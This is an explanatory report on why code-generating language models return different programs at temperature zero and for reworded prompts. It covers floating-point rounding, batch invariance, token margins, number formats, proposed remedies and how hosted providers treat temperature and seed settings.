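# Measuring whether language models generate the same code on repeated runs and reworded prompts at temperature zero

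## The two tests and the terms they need

Language models that generate code take a description of a programming task in ordinary words and return a program. The program can change when someone sends the same description again or describes the task in different words, and researchers test for both kinds of change. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks the next piece of text. Researchers commonly set it to zero before either test to keep the output from changing, but this only partly prevents changes.

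Take the request "Write a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the original order." Suppose a user sends it twice, word for word, and gets these two functions back:

```python
def dedupe(items):
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

```python
def dedupe(items):
    unique = []
    for x in items:
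        if x not in unique:
            unique.append(x)
    return unique
```

A colleague then words the task as "Give me a Python function that returns the distinct items of a list in order of first appearance", and the model returns a single line of work:

```python
def dedupe(items):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

Comparing the two loops tests repeatability, which is how consistently a model returns the same program across repeated runs of an identical prompt under the same stated settings. Comparing the one-line version with either loop tests paraphrase robustness, which is how consistently the model returns the same program for different wordings of the same task.

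Papers use different terms for these properties. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, use "non-determinism" for inconsistency between programs from separate requests with identical prompts, which is a lack of repeatability, and they note that other researchers call it variance, randomness or instability. "Robustness" often requires correctness as well as consistency. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) defines it as keeping behaviour both correct and consistent when the input changes in form but not in meaning. Neither of the two tests in this report measures correctness, so a model that returned the same faulty function to every user, however they phrased the request, would score perfectly on both. Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026), in *Code Roulette*, a study of reworded coding prompts, deliberately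 leave correctness out because a user might still receive a wrong program.

### How a model writes code

A model builds a program from tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or stretches of whitespace. Its vocabulary is fixed and typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, describes the cycle that produces each token. The model processes its context (the instructions, the request and any code it has already produced) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding procedure uses these scores to select one token. The software appends that token to the context, and the cycle repeats.

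When the decoder selects at random, it first needs probabilities, and the softmax function supplies them. For a vocabulary of $K$ tokens with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of token $i$ at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) traces the temperature parameter $T$ to work by Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski in 1985 and gives its usual range as 0 to 2. A high $T$ flattens the distribution over tokens, and a low $T$ concentrates it on the top-scoring ones.

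Suppose the model has produced the line `def dedupe(items):` and the body comes next. Ignoring indentation and the rest of the vocabulary, the candidates for the next token are `result`, `unique` and `return`, with logits of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.4. At $T = 1$, the exponentials of the logits are about 7.39, 4.95 and 1.49, which sum to 13.83, and dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities. At $T = 0.2$, dividing the logits by $T$ before taking exponentials spreads them out to 10, 8 and 2.

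| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.2 | Limit as T goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `result` | 2.0 | 0.534 | 0.881 | 1 |
| `unique` | 1.6 | 0.358 | 0.119 | 0 |
| `return` | 0.4 | 0.108 | 0.0003 | 0 |

Even at $T = 0.2$, which many people would consider low, a random draw lands on `unique` about one time in eight. If a program contained ten steps with exactly these odds, two independent runs would agree on all ten about 9% of the time at $T = 0.2$, and about once in 5,000 pairs at $T = 1$. A single early difference also affects later steps, because the chosen token becomes part of their context. For example, a function that creates `unique` on its first line will use it later, while one that starts with `return` needs no loop.

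The last column of the table follows from the ratio of the second most likely token's probability to the top token's, which is $\exp(-(z_1 - z_2)/T)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the top two logits. With a gap of 0.4 between them, the second token is 0.67 times as likely as the top token at $T = 1$, 0.14 times as likely at $T = 0.2$, and 0.0003 times as likely at $T = 0.05$. As $T$ approaches zero, so does the ratio, and the top token's probability approaches 1. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) states this as a theorem that softmax tends to argmax, the function that picks out the largest entry.

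A temperature of zero should produce greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring next token. Setting $T = 0$ in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as a special case and switches to greedy or near-greedy selection, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. They also note that if two tokens share the top logit exactly, the limit as $T$ approaches zero splits the probability evenly between them, whereas a greedy decoder applies a fixed rule (typically the lowest position in the vocabulary) and so makes the same choice every time.

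### What temperature zero settles

People often treat "is the output deterministic?" as one question when it contains at least three:

- Does the sampler draw at random?
- Does the computation give the same logits each time?
- Does a changed prompt lead to the same program?

Temperature zero removes only the random draw, and fixing the seed is another way to make that draw repeatable. Samplers use pseudo-random number generators, which are deterministic algorithms that start from a seed, so a run at $T = 1$ will repeat exactly if the seed, the logits and the rest of the decoding procedure stay the same. A request for temperature zero may also have no effect. *PerfArena* (2026), a benchmark of code performance, reports that some providers' interfaces ignore the request or accept only their default temperature.

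Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest logit, so if the logits shift slightly between runs, it may pick a different token. In the worked example, a shift in the third decimal place would change nothing, but if the logits were 2.000 and 1.999, it could turn `result` into `unique`. Such shifts occur because computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests a server is processing at the same moment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also significantly alter a model's responses.

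*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the arithmetic. The company ran one prompt, which asked for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman rather than code, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. When it switched to arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Decoding was greedy in both cases, so random sampling cannot explain the 80 versions.

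The confusion persists in recent work. In *Beyond Pass@k*, a paper about measuring the reliability of coding agents, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write that at temperature zero the model always selects the highest-probability token, "producing deterministic output". The selection rule is deterministic, but it produces deterministic output only if the logits are also deterministic.

Now suppose that decoding is greedy and the computation repeats to the last digit. The model is then a fixed function from prompts to programs, but it can still give different outputs for different prompts. The reworded request in the opening example consists of different tokens, so the model computes different logits from the start, and `return` may now score highest where `result` did before. A model can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still have very poor paraphrase robustness. Perfect paraphrase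 robustness, however, requires perfect repeatability, at least under strict notions of sameness such as identical text. If every run of one wording matches every run of another, then the runs of each wording must also match among themselves.

A "changed prompt" also includes changes to context the user didn't type. Hydari and Iqbal note that software may add material such as retrieved documents, stored memory, available tools and policy instructions to the context before it reaches the model. The same typed request can therefore result in different prompts, so a repeatability test has to hold the whole context fixed.

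Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, give the wording question a formal shape. Let $M(t)$ be the program that model $M$ returns for an original description $t$, and $M(x)$ the program for a variant $x$. One definition they offer for generative models counts $x$ as a failure when the distance between $M(t)$ and $M(x)$ reaches some threshold $\delta$. The quantity of interest is then the distance from $t$ to the nearest failing variant,

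$$\Delta(t, M) = \min_{x} \{\, \|x, t\| \;:\; \|M(t), M(x)\| \geq \delta \,\}$$

or, in words, how little someone can alter the description before the program changes substantially. "Failure" in this sense means a different program, which need not be a wrong one.

The notation assumes that $M(t)$ is a single program. If the model is not perfectly repeatable, sending $t$ twice may give two programs at distance $\delta$ or more from each other. A tester who runs each wording once would then attribute the difference to the wording when it came from the computation. Paleyes and colleagues guard against this by sending every prompt five times at temperature zero and measuring how much the programs from the unaltered prompt differ from one another.

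### Four senses of "the same program"

Both definitions depend on the word "same", which can mean at least four things. Two programs have the same text if they match character for character. They have the same structure if a parser turns both into the same syntax tree, which is a nested outline of a program's loops, conditions and calls, without layout or comments. They have the same behaviour if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, even if those outputs are wrong. They have the same test verdict if both pass, or both fail, a given set of tests.

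Of the three functions from the opening, the two loops differ in text, but they have the same structure if the comparison ignores variable names, and they behave identically. The one-line version has a different structure but returns the same result as the loops for any list of numbers or strings. On a list of lists, it stops with an error because Python does not accept a list as a dictionary key, while the loops handle that input. A test suite that contains only numbers would therefore pass all three programs and miss this difference in behaviour.

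Evaluators must choose how much of a program's behaviour to compare. Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, works through an insertion-sort task with paraphrased prompts, six programs and 121 inputs. Checking whether the function alters its input list distinguishes a version that sorts in place from the others. Someone who cares only about the sorted values could reasonably call them all the same.

The same model can score anywhere from zero to perfect on repeatability, depending on whether "the same code" means identical text or the same test verdict. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked several models at temperature zero to implement a d-ary heap, a data structure for priority queues, in Python. Mistral Medium produced 50 different texts in 50 runs, and all 50 passed their tests. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the same text every time. This was a single task, and the models wrote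 the tests themselves as part of each program, so the shared verdict is weaker evidence than a pass on one fixed suite would be.

### Who needs which property

Researchers need repeatability because a published score based on one run per task may not come out the same when someone else repeats the experiment. The same test verdict on each task is enough to reproduce a benchmark score, but a study of the code itself, such as its style or security flaws, needs more than matching verdicts. Ouyang and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on code generation from the two years before their study and found that only 21.1% considered non-determinism in their experiments.

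Text and structure matter to a team that reviews and maintains code, even when behaviour does not change. Someone who regenerates a function and gets a loop in place of a dictionary call has to read it again, and so does whoever debugs it later. Paleyes and colleagues argue for measuring structure separately because similar prompts can return very different implementations, which affects review, maintenance and trust even if the programs do the same job.

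Services with many users depend on paraphrase robustness, since people word the same requirement differently according to their background and experience. Paul and colleagues ask whether one synonym in a task description can lead to a completely different program, and how many words a developer has to change to get the right code when the first attempt is wrong. If a model is very sensitive to wording, the service might have to guide its users more, and Paleyes and colleagues suggest follow-up questions as part of the prompting process.

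## Why greedy decoding can return different text

On a shared server, other users' requests often cause the small shifts in the logits that can change which token greedy decoding picks. These requests affect how many the server processes together. This changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the last digits of the logits.

### Addition that depends on order

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. In an example from Thinking Machines with three decimal digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the format has no room for the rest of 1,253.4. Real formats use binary digits but lose the excess in the same way, and how much they lose depends on which numbers meet first. Python shows this with two groupings of one sum:

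```python
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20   # gives 0.0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)   # gives 0.1
```

In the first line, 0.1 is lost because it is too small to change 1e20, a one followed by twenty zeros. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. In the Thinking Machines article, Horace He also added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero.

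Numbers inside a language model are rarely so extreme, but the formats are much less precise than Python's. Servers commonly run models in one of two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. BF16 keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one and FP16 keeps 10, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first makes 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives 1.0, because each is less than half the gap and the result rounds back down. FP32 gives the same answer in both orders here, though not for every sum.

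### How traffic changes the order

Computing each logit takes many matrix multiplications, and each number in the result of a multiplication is a sum, often of thousands of products. Most language models run on GPUs, chips that carry out each operation with a routine called a kernel, which divides the work among the chip's cores. When the server is processing many requests at once, there are enough sums for each core to compute whole ones. With only a few requests, that would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum into pieces, adds the pieces on different cores and then combines the subtotals. One core might compute ((a + b) + c) + d, while two cores would compute (a + b) + (c + d), and the results can differ in the last digit.

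Kernels for very small batches may also use different hardware instructions, which add numbers in their own order. Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, can also vary because servers often store results for the start of a prompt and reuse them. In one of He's examples, a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32. It needs four blocks to process 128 tokens together, but five if it processes 80 stored tokens separately from 48 new ones (three for the stored tokens and two for the new ones). The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on which results the server had stored.

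Batch invariance means that the numbers computed for a request do not depend on which other requests share its batch, or how many. Standard kernels often lack this property. Horace He multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then repeated the multiplication with that row as the first of 2,048, and the results for the row differed by as much as 1,669.25. His inputs produced very large partial sums, so the size of this gap is a poor guide to what happens in language models, but exact arithmetic would have given no gap. Since batch size depends on server load, a user's logits depend on traffic that the user can neither see nor control.

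Batching does not always change a model's logits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on an NVIDIA GPU with several text lengths and batch sizes. With texts of 384 tokens, batching changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of steps for batches of 8 and 16, and at none for batches of 32. With 512 tokens, it changed nothing at any batch size tested. Someone who tested only the 512-token texts would have concluded that the system was perfectly repeatable. They also found that Apple's Metal software produced identical numbers for matrix shapes at which NVIDIA's produced different ones, so the lack of batch invariance comes from how engineers write kernels and is not an unavoidable result of rounding.

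### Why concurrent threads are the wrong culprit

A common explanation, which He rejects, is concurrency. A GPU runs thousands of small tasks, or threads, at once, and if it adds their results in whatever order they finish, the rounding will vary at random. A reply in *A question on determinism*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, attributes changing outputs to inherent nondeterminism in GPU arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues likewise write that operations across multiple threads can give different results depending on execution order, a sentence that He quotes as an example of this explanation.

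One GPU operation, the atomic add, does behave this way. It adds every core's contribution to the total, but in an unpredictable order. According to He, however, the forward pass, the computation that turns a context into logits, typically contains no atomic adds. Kernels either give each core its own sums or combine subtotals in a fixed order. When he multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, he got exactly the same bits every time. A server that received the same set of requests, grouped the same way, would return the same outputs. The variation is visible only to an individual user, who doesn't know what requests others are sending.

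Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that repeated runs matched bit for bit at batch sizes from 1 to 32, as long as the number format and batch size stayed fixed. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty processed each text alone twice before processing it in a batch, and the two solo passes chose the same tokens in every valid run.

The concurrency account is right that rounding makes order matter, and kernels split sums because the hardware is parallel. Some operations do use atomic adds, including one that is common in training. But if threads caused the variation, a tester with a private machine would still see the output vary. On He's account, the output should stay the same unless the software, hardware or grouping of requests changes.

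### From a last digit to a different program

Whether a small numerical change matters depends on the token margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logit at a step. Du and colleagues state the exact condition for a token flip, meaning a step at which two computations pick different tokens. Let $z(a)$ be the logit of the winning token $a$ in the first computation, and let $\Delta z(a)$ be how much that logit changes in the second. Leaving exact ties aside, the winner changes if and only if some other token $b$ satisfies

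$$\Delta z(b) - \Delta z(a) > z(a) - z(b)$$

The decoder switches from $a$ to $b$ only if $b$ gains on $a$ by more than the gap between them. Take the near-tie from the previous section, with logits of 2.000 for `result` and 1.999 for `unique`. If rounding raises both by 0.010, the decoder still picks `result`. If it lowers `result` by 0.002 and leaves `unique` unchanged, the decoder picks `unique`. If no logit moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the decoder's choice cannot change when the margin is above $2\varepsilon$.

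BF16 makes very small margins more likely because the values it can represent are far apart. Logits between 8 and 16 can only be multiples of 0.0625, so two tokens whose logits differ by less than that may tie exactly. Du and colleagues ran a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, on 100 school mathematics problems in both BF16 and FP16, and 59 of the outputs differed between the two formats. In 30 of those 59 cases, the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16 at the step where the researchers measured the margin. The median margin was about 0.00001 for the outputs that differed and 5.9 for those that matched. Rounding error inside the model was about the same size in both groups, so the closeness of the top two logits distinguished the groups.

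Since a flipped token changes the context for every later token, the two outputs can differ greatly after it. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, which capped outputs at 256 tokens, 24 of the 59 diverging pairs differed in length, one by 236 tokens.

The 1,000 Feynman texts from the Thinking Machines experiment show where such branches occur. Qwen3-235B generated the texts, each 1,000 tokens long, and all of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The most common of the 80 distinct texts appeared only 78 times, so most of the branching must have happened later, among the 992. Because the texts were prose, the count of 80 does not show how many versions of a program the same model would write.

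### How often tokens flip, and why length matters

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured a flip rate for code in *MarginGate*. They decoded requests in batches of various sizes and compared each output with a batch-invariant reference, counting steps only up to the first difference because the tokens after it follow different text. Across five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) and three sets of problems, 0.3% to 1.3% of steps flipped. On HumanEval, which contains Python programming tasks, the rate ranged from 0.51% for Llama-3.1-8B to 1.27% for Qwen2.5-7B. Four of the five models had a higher rate on HumanEval than on MATH500, which contains mathematics problems, so the formal grammar of code doesn't seem to make flips less common.

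Even a tiny flip rate adds up over a long output. If each token has an independent chance $p$ of flipping, two runs of $n$ tokens match with probability

$$P(\text{match}) = (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.0005$, or one flip in 2,000 tokens, a 200-token program matches with probability 0.90 and a 1,000-token program with probability 0.61. Chu and colleagues measured a rate about ten times higher for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, which lowers those probabilities to 0.36 and 0.006. These last two estimates are probably too low for two ordinary runs, because the runs may happen to use the same order of addition and then match completely.

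The formula is only an approximation because flips cluster at steps with small margins. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared single and batched processing over 32,640 prediction steps in FP16 and found 62 flips, all among the 1,405 steps with a margin below 0.05. The Feynman texts also depart from the formula. With a constant 0.0005 chance of diverging at each token, about 50 of the 1,000 completions would be expected to diverge within the first 102 tokens, but none did.

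Clustered risk can raise or lower the chance of a match. Suppose a 1,000-token program has one step with a 50% chance of flipping and 999 steps with no risk. The average risk is still 0.0005 per token, but the program matches with probability 0.50, instead of 0.61 when the risk is spread evenly. If instead half of the programs have no risk and the other half have a risk of 0.001 per token, the average chance of a match rises to 0.68. Runs are also not independent of each other. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found exactly the same error statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the kernels used one order of addition for all three. Two runs sent in quick succession on a quiet server could agree simply because the server computed both the same way.

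Yuan and colleagues attribute the greater divergence of long outputs partly to small errors that accumulate as the model writes. Chu and colleagues found no such build-up. In the numbers that a model stores for each earlier token, the deviation from the reference stayed flat until the first token flipped, then jumped by a factor of at least 12. On this evidence, a long program is less repeatable mainly because it has more steps at which two tokens with close scores can swap rank.

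### Hardware and number formats

Factors other than batch size also alter the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on all 12 combinations of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran each combination in BF16, FP16 and FP32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

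The paper's most cited result is for one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The standard deviation of output length across configurations averaged about 9,190 tokens in BF16. The abstract describes the BF16 figures as up to 9% variation and a 9,000-token difference, but they are standard deviations, so the gap between the highest and lowest values is larger. However, with only 30 problems, one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

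On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accuracy was much steadier, with a standard deviation of at most 2.31 points in BF16, but the generated text was not. The table gives results for the easy problems. A task counts as diverging if any of its 12 outputs differed, and the length figures are average standard deviations in tokens.

| Model | Tasks diverging, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Length spread, BF16 | Length spread, FP32 |
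|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 11.0% | 5,508 | 263 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 100% | 97.3% | 13.2% | 4,733 | 106 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.5% | 16.5% | 0% | 7.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.2% | 41.8% | 3.9% | 31.0 | 0.5 |

In BF16, the outputs for a task first diverged after 35 to 54 tokens on average, depending on the model. The reasoning models' outputs varied far more in length, partly because they could write up to 32,768 tokens, against 2,048 for the others, and partly because their top two candidate tokens were often nearly tied, as Yuan and colleagues found. The comparison covers different machines, so it overstates the variation someone would see by repeating a prompt on one machine. It is closer to what a researcher would see when trying to reproduce another laboratory's results.

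The same model may run in the BF16 number format on one of an operator's machines and in FP16 on another, depending on software defaults. Du and colleagues kept the GPU fixed and changed only the format. With TinyLlama-1.1B, 64% of HumanEval prompts and 70% of prompts from MBPP, another set of Python tasks, gave different outputs in the two formats. Across all their models and benchmarks, the share ranged from 49% to 100%. When both runs used FP32, every TinyLlama output matched. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the rounding behind these differences. The smallest nonzero change in the margin was 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, as expected from BF16 having three fewer binary digits of precision.

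Programs with different text often got the same test result. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HumanEval, the BF16 and FP16 token sequences were identical on 26.2% of problems, while the programs' test results agreed on 97.6%. Correctness changed more often in school mathematics, where the same model's answers switched between right and wrong on 19 of 100 problems. Its total score moved only from 27 to 28, so a benchmark score can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change.

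### Partial remedies

Deterministic serving modes, covered in the next section, aim to keep the order of addition the same across a whole system. Several researchers have instead tried to remove most of the variation with smaller changes.

Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores a model's weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each multiplication. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of examples diverged across configurations, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32. Rounding errors still occur, but they are usually too small to change which of two logits is larger.

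Du and colleagues recompute only the last multiplication, which produces the logits, in FP32, and only when the token margin falls below 0.001. For TinyLlama, this raised agreement between BF16 and FP16 on HumanEval from 36% to 61% and added less than 4% to the running time. Recomputing at every step was slower and raised agreement only to 56%, because it also altered steps on which the two formats had agreed. The method gave no benefit at a batch size of 8, so by itself it would do little for a busy server.

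MarginGate, the method of Chu and colleagues, checks low-margin steps against a deterministic computation and corrects any token that differs. It saves time over checking every token only when low-margin steps are fairly rare. On mathematics problems, it made every Llama-3.1-8B output match the reference by checking all steps with a margin below 4, which were 18.56% of the total. The threshold had to be that high because a single missed flip can change the rest of the output. These checks added 29% to the running time, compared with 64.6% for a method that checks every token. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had so many low-margin steps that 49.5% of its steps needed checks, which added 84.5% to the running time, compared with 72% for checking every token.

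Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty try to make the model itself more decisive through fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. They add a penalty to the usual training loss whenever the token margin falls below a target $m$:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \max(0,\; m - \text{token margin})$$

Here $L_{CE}$ is the standard loss for predicting the next token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They set $m$ to twice the 99.9th percentile of the changes that batching caused in the margin. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems, training with the penalty cut flips by 35% and lowered the share of outputs that diverged from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips occurred at the same typical margin as before, because training doesn't change the hardware's rounding. The largest models they trained had about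 half a billion parameters. A model trained on mathematics became no more stable on MBPP's Python tasks, so the method has not yet shown any benefit for code.

### The mixture-of-experts hypothesis

In 2023, some users of OpenAI's models proposed another cause, the routing in mixture-of-experts models. These models contain groups of sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023) summarises an August 2023 blog post arguing that this routing made GPT-4's output vary at temperature zero. The blog post's evidence was that GPT-4's output varied substantially more across repeated calls than the output of other OpenAI models. A post in another OpenAI forum thread, *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is set*, lists this and the floating-point explanation as the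 two most plausible theories.

The proposed mechanism relies on each expert having limited room. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) gives the usual capacity of an expert as

$$B_e = \text{round}\left(\frac{kCBT}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $k$ the number that each token uses, $B$ the number of requests in the batch, $T$ the number of tokens per request and $C$ a slack factor. With 8 experts, 2 per token, no extra slack ($C = 1$) and four requests of 16 tokens each, every expert has room for 16 tokens. If 20 tokens choose the same expert, four of them lose that part of the computation. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023), the paper that the forum post cites, describes how a token can even miss out on every expert it chose. Which tokens lose their places can depend on who else is in the batch, as *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024)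 also explains. The resulting change in the logits could be much larger than a rounding error.

This mechanism is real, but the evidence that it explained GPT-4's behaviour was weak. OpenAI had not confirmed the model's architecture, and GPT-4 could have varied more for other reasons, such as different hardware or smaller token margins. Outputs can also vary without mixture-of-experts routing, as they did in the models Chu and colleagues tested, which had no experts. The routing doesn't always cause variation, either. In the Thinking Machines experiment, changing only the kernels made all 1,000 outputs from Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, identical. Du and colleagues also got identical repeated runs from another such model, OLMoE, but they used fixed batches, so their result doesn't show whether different neighbours in the batch would change the output.

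How much other requests can affect a user's output depends partly on the routing rule. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) describes a default router that picks the top experts for each token from that token's own scores. Without a capacity limit, other requests affect this choice only through rounding, but a rounding error that sends a token to a different expert could change that token's logits considerably. The paper's proposed router speeds up the model by letting tokens use experts that other tokens in the batch have already activated. With such a router, a user's output could depend on other people's requests even if every kernel were batch-invariant.

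## What temperature-zero settings guarantee in practice

Most leading hosted models no longer run at temperature zero, even when a user requests it. *PerfArena*, whose results were completed in November 2026, compares programs from 13 hosted models. Only two, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, generated their programs at temperature zero. The other 11 used their default temperature because the provider either ignored the setting or accepted only the default.

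### Hosted models that accept, ignore or refuse the setting

A provider that ignores the temperature setting still returns a program, so the user may never notice, whereas a provider that refuses the setting returns an error. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* states that Google's servers ignore temperature for this model, along with top-k and top-p, two settings that restrict the random draw to the most likely tokens. The model's specification page, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, lists a default temperature of 1.0, so someone who requests zero and measures repeatability is measuring it at 1.0.

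Google suggests that developers control determinism with the thinking level, which sets how much the model reasons before it answers, and a response schema, which prescribes the output format. Both may narrow the range of programs the model generates, but neither removes random sampling.

Anthropic does not allow temperature zero on many of its models. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), any temperature other than the default causes an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and can do so on Haiku 5.5. The same applies to top-k on these models. Setting top-k to 1 would otherwise give greedy decoding, because it leaves only the highest-scoring token to choose from. Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts a temperature, since an entry from November 2026 describes what happens when a request sets one. Even where Anthropic accepts zero, results at 0.0 "will not be fully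 deterministic", according to *Method*, a reference page for its Ruby library.

OpenAI also accepts only the default temperature on its reasoning models, as *PerfArena* reports. LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many providers, tells users of its older versions to leave temperature unset for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI rejects it. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message for a request at temperature 0.2, which lists 1 as the only supported value. GPT-5.4 may be an exception. A user in another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, writes that it accepts a temperature setting if the request contains no reasoning setting.

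| Model | Request for temperature zero | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Refused | *PerfArena*, LiteLLM |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 | Refused | *PerfArena* |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Refused | Anthropic |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5 | Sometimes refused | Anthropic |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Refused | *PerfArena* |
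| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ignored | Google Cloud |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in its default thinking mode | Ignored | *PerfArena* |
| xAI Grok 4.6 | Accepted | *PerfArena* |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash | Accepted | *PerfArena* |

*PerfArena* used one program per model for each combination of problem and programming language, so its results don't show whether the two models that accept a temperature of zero would return the same program on a second run.

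Software between the user and the provider can also change the request. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, silently ignores these settings for Claude Sonnet 5, whereas Anthropic's own interface returns an error. Agno, a library for building AI agents, used to drop an explicit zero for Claude models because its code checked only whether the value counted as true. In Python, 0.0 counts as false:

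```python
if temperature:               # false for 0.0: the request omits it
    request["temperature"] = temperature

if temperature is not None:   # true for 0.0: the request includes it
    request["temperature"] = temperature
```

Under the first version, a user who asked for a temperature of 0.1 got it, but a user who asked for zero got the default of about 1. Agno has since switched to the second check, which it describes as giving deterministic output, although Anthropic doesn't promise that.

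### What seeds, model names and backend identifiers fix

A seed fixes the random numbers a sampler uses to select tokens, but not the token probabilities. Suppose the sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks `result` if the number is below that token's probability, which is 0.534 in the earlier example at a temperature of 1. If it draws 0.533, it picks `result`, but if rounding lowers the probability to 0.532, it picks a different token with the same draw. Cohere, which hosts its own models, tells developers that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but that model updates may invalidate the seed.

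A dated model name, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, refers to one release of a model. Newer names often have no date. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists the default snapshot (the fixed version that the name refers to) as `gpt-6-astra`, and Anthropic's `claude-opus-5-5` has no date either. The weights behind an undated name may never change, but a user can't tell from the name whether they do.

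Even if the weights stay fixed, the provider can change how it runs them. Anthropic announced in a release note of 3 November 2026 that text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries a hidden watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Opus 4.7 had already been available since April. Anthropic adds that Sonnet 4.6 text may lack the watermark if the request changes the temperature, top-k or top-p, which suggests that the watermark affects how the system selects tokens. If so, the same prompt sent to the same model name could return different programs before and after the change.

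Some providers return a backend identifier with each response, a code that labels the configuration of the serving system. A tester can use it to detect that the configuration changed between two runs, but not to keep the configuration the same. Two responses with the same identifier may still come from batches of different sizes.

Providers also withdraw models. Claude Sonnet 4, which produced identical text in all 50 of Jacopin's runs of the heap task, has returned only errors on Anthropic's interface since 15 June 2026. Researchers can apply to Anthropic for continued access, but most users can no longer check this result.

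### Hidden context and hidden reasoning

As Hydari and Iqbal noted, a model's context can include material the user did not type. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released a version of its code execution tool whose description to the model mentions a 90-second time limit, so that the model can plan long computations. Developers choose that version by name and can keep it fixed. But users may have no way of knowing when the wording changes in a hidden system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions to the model.

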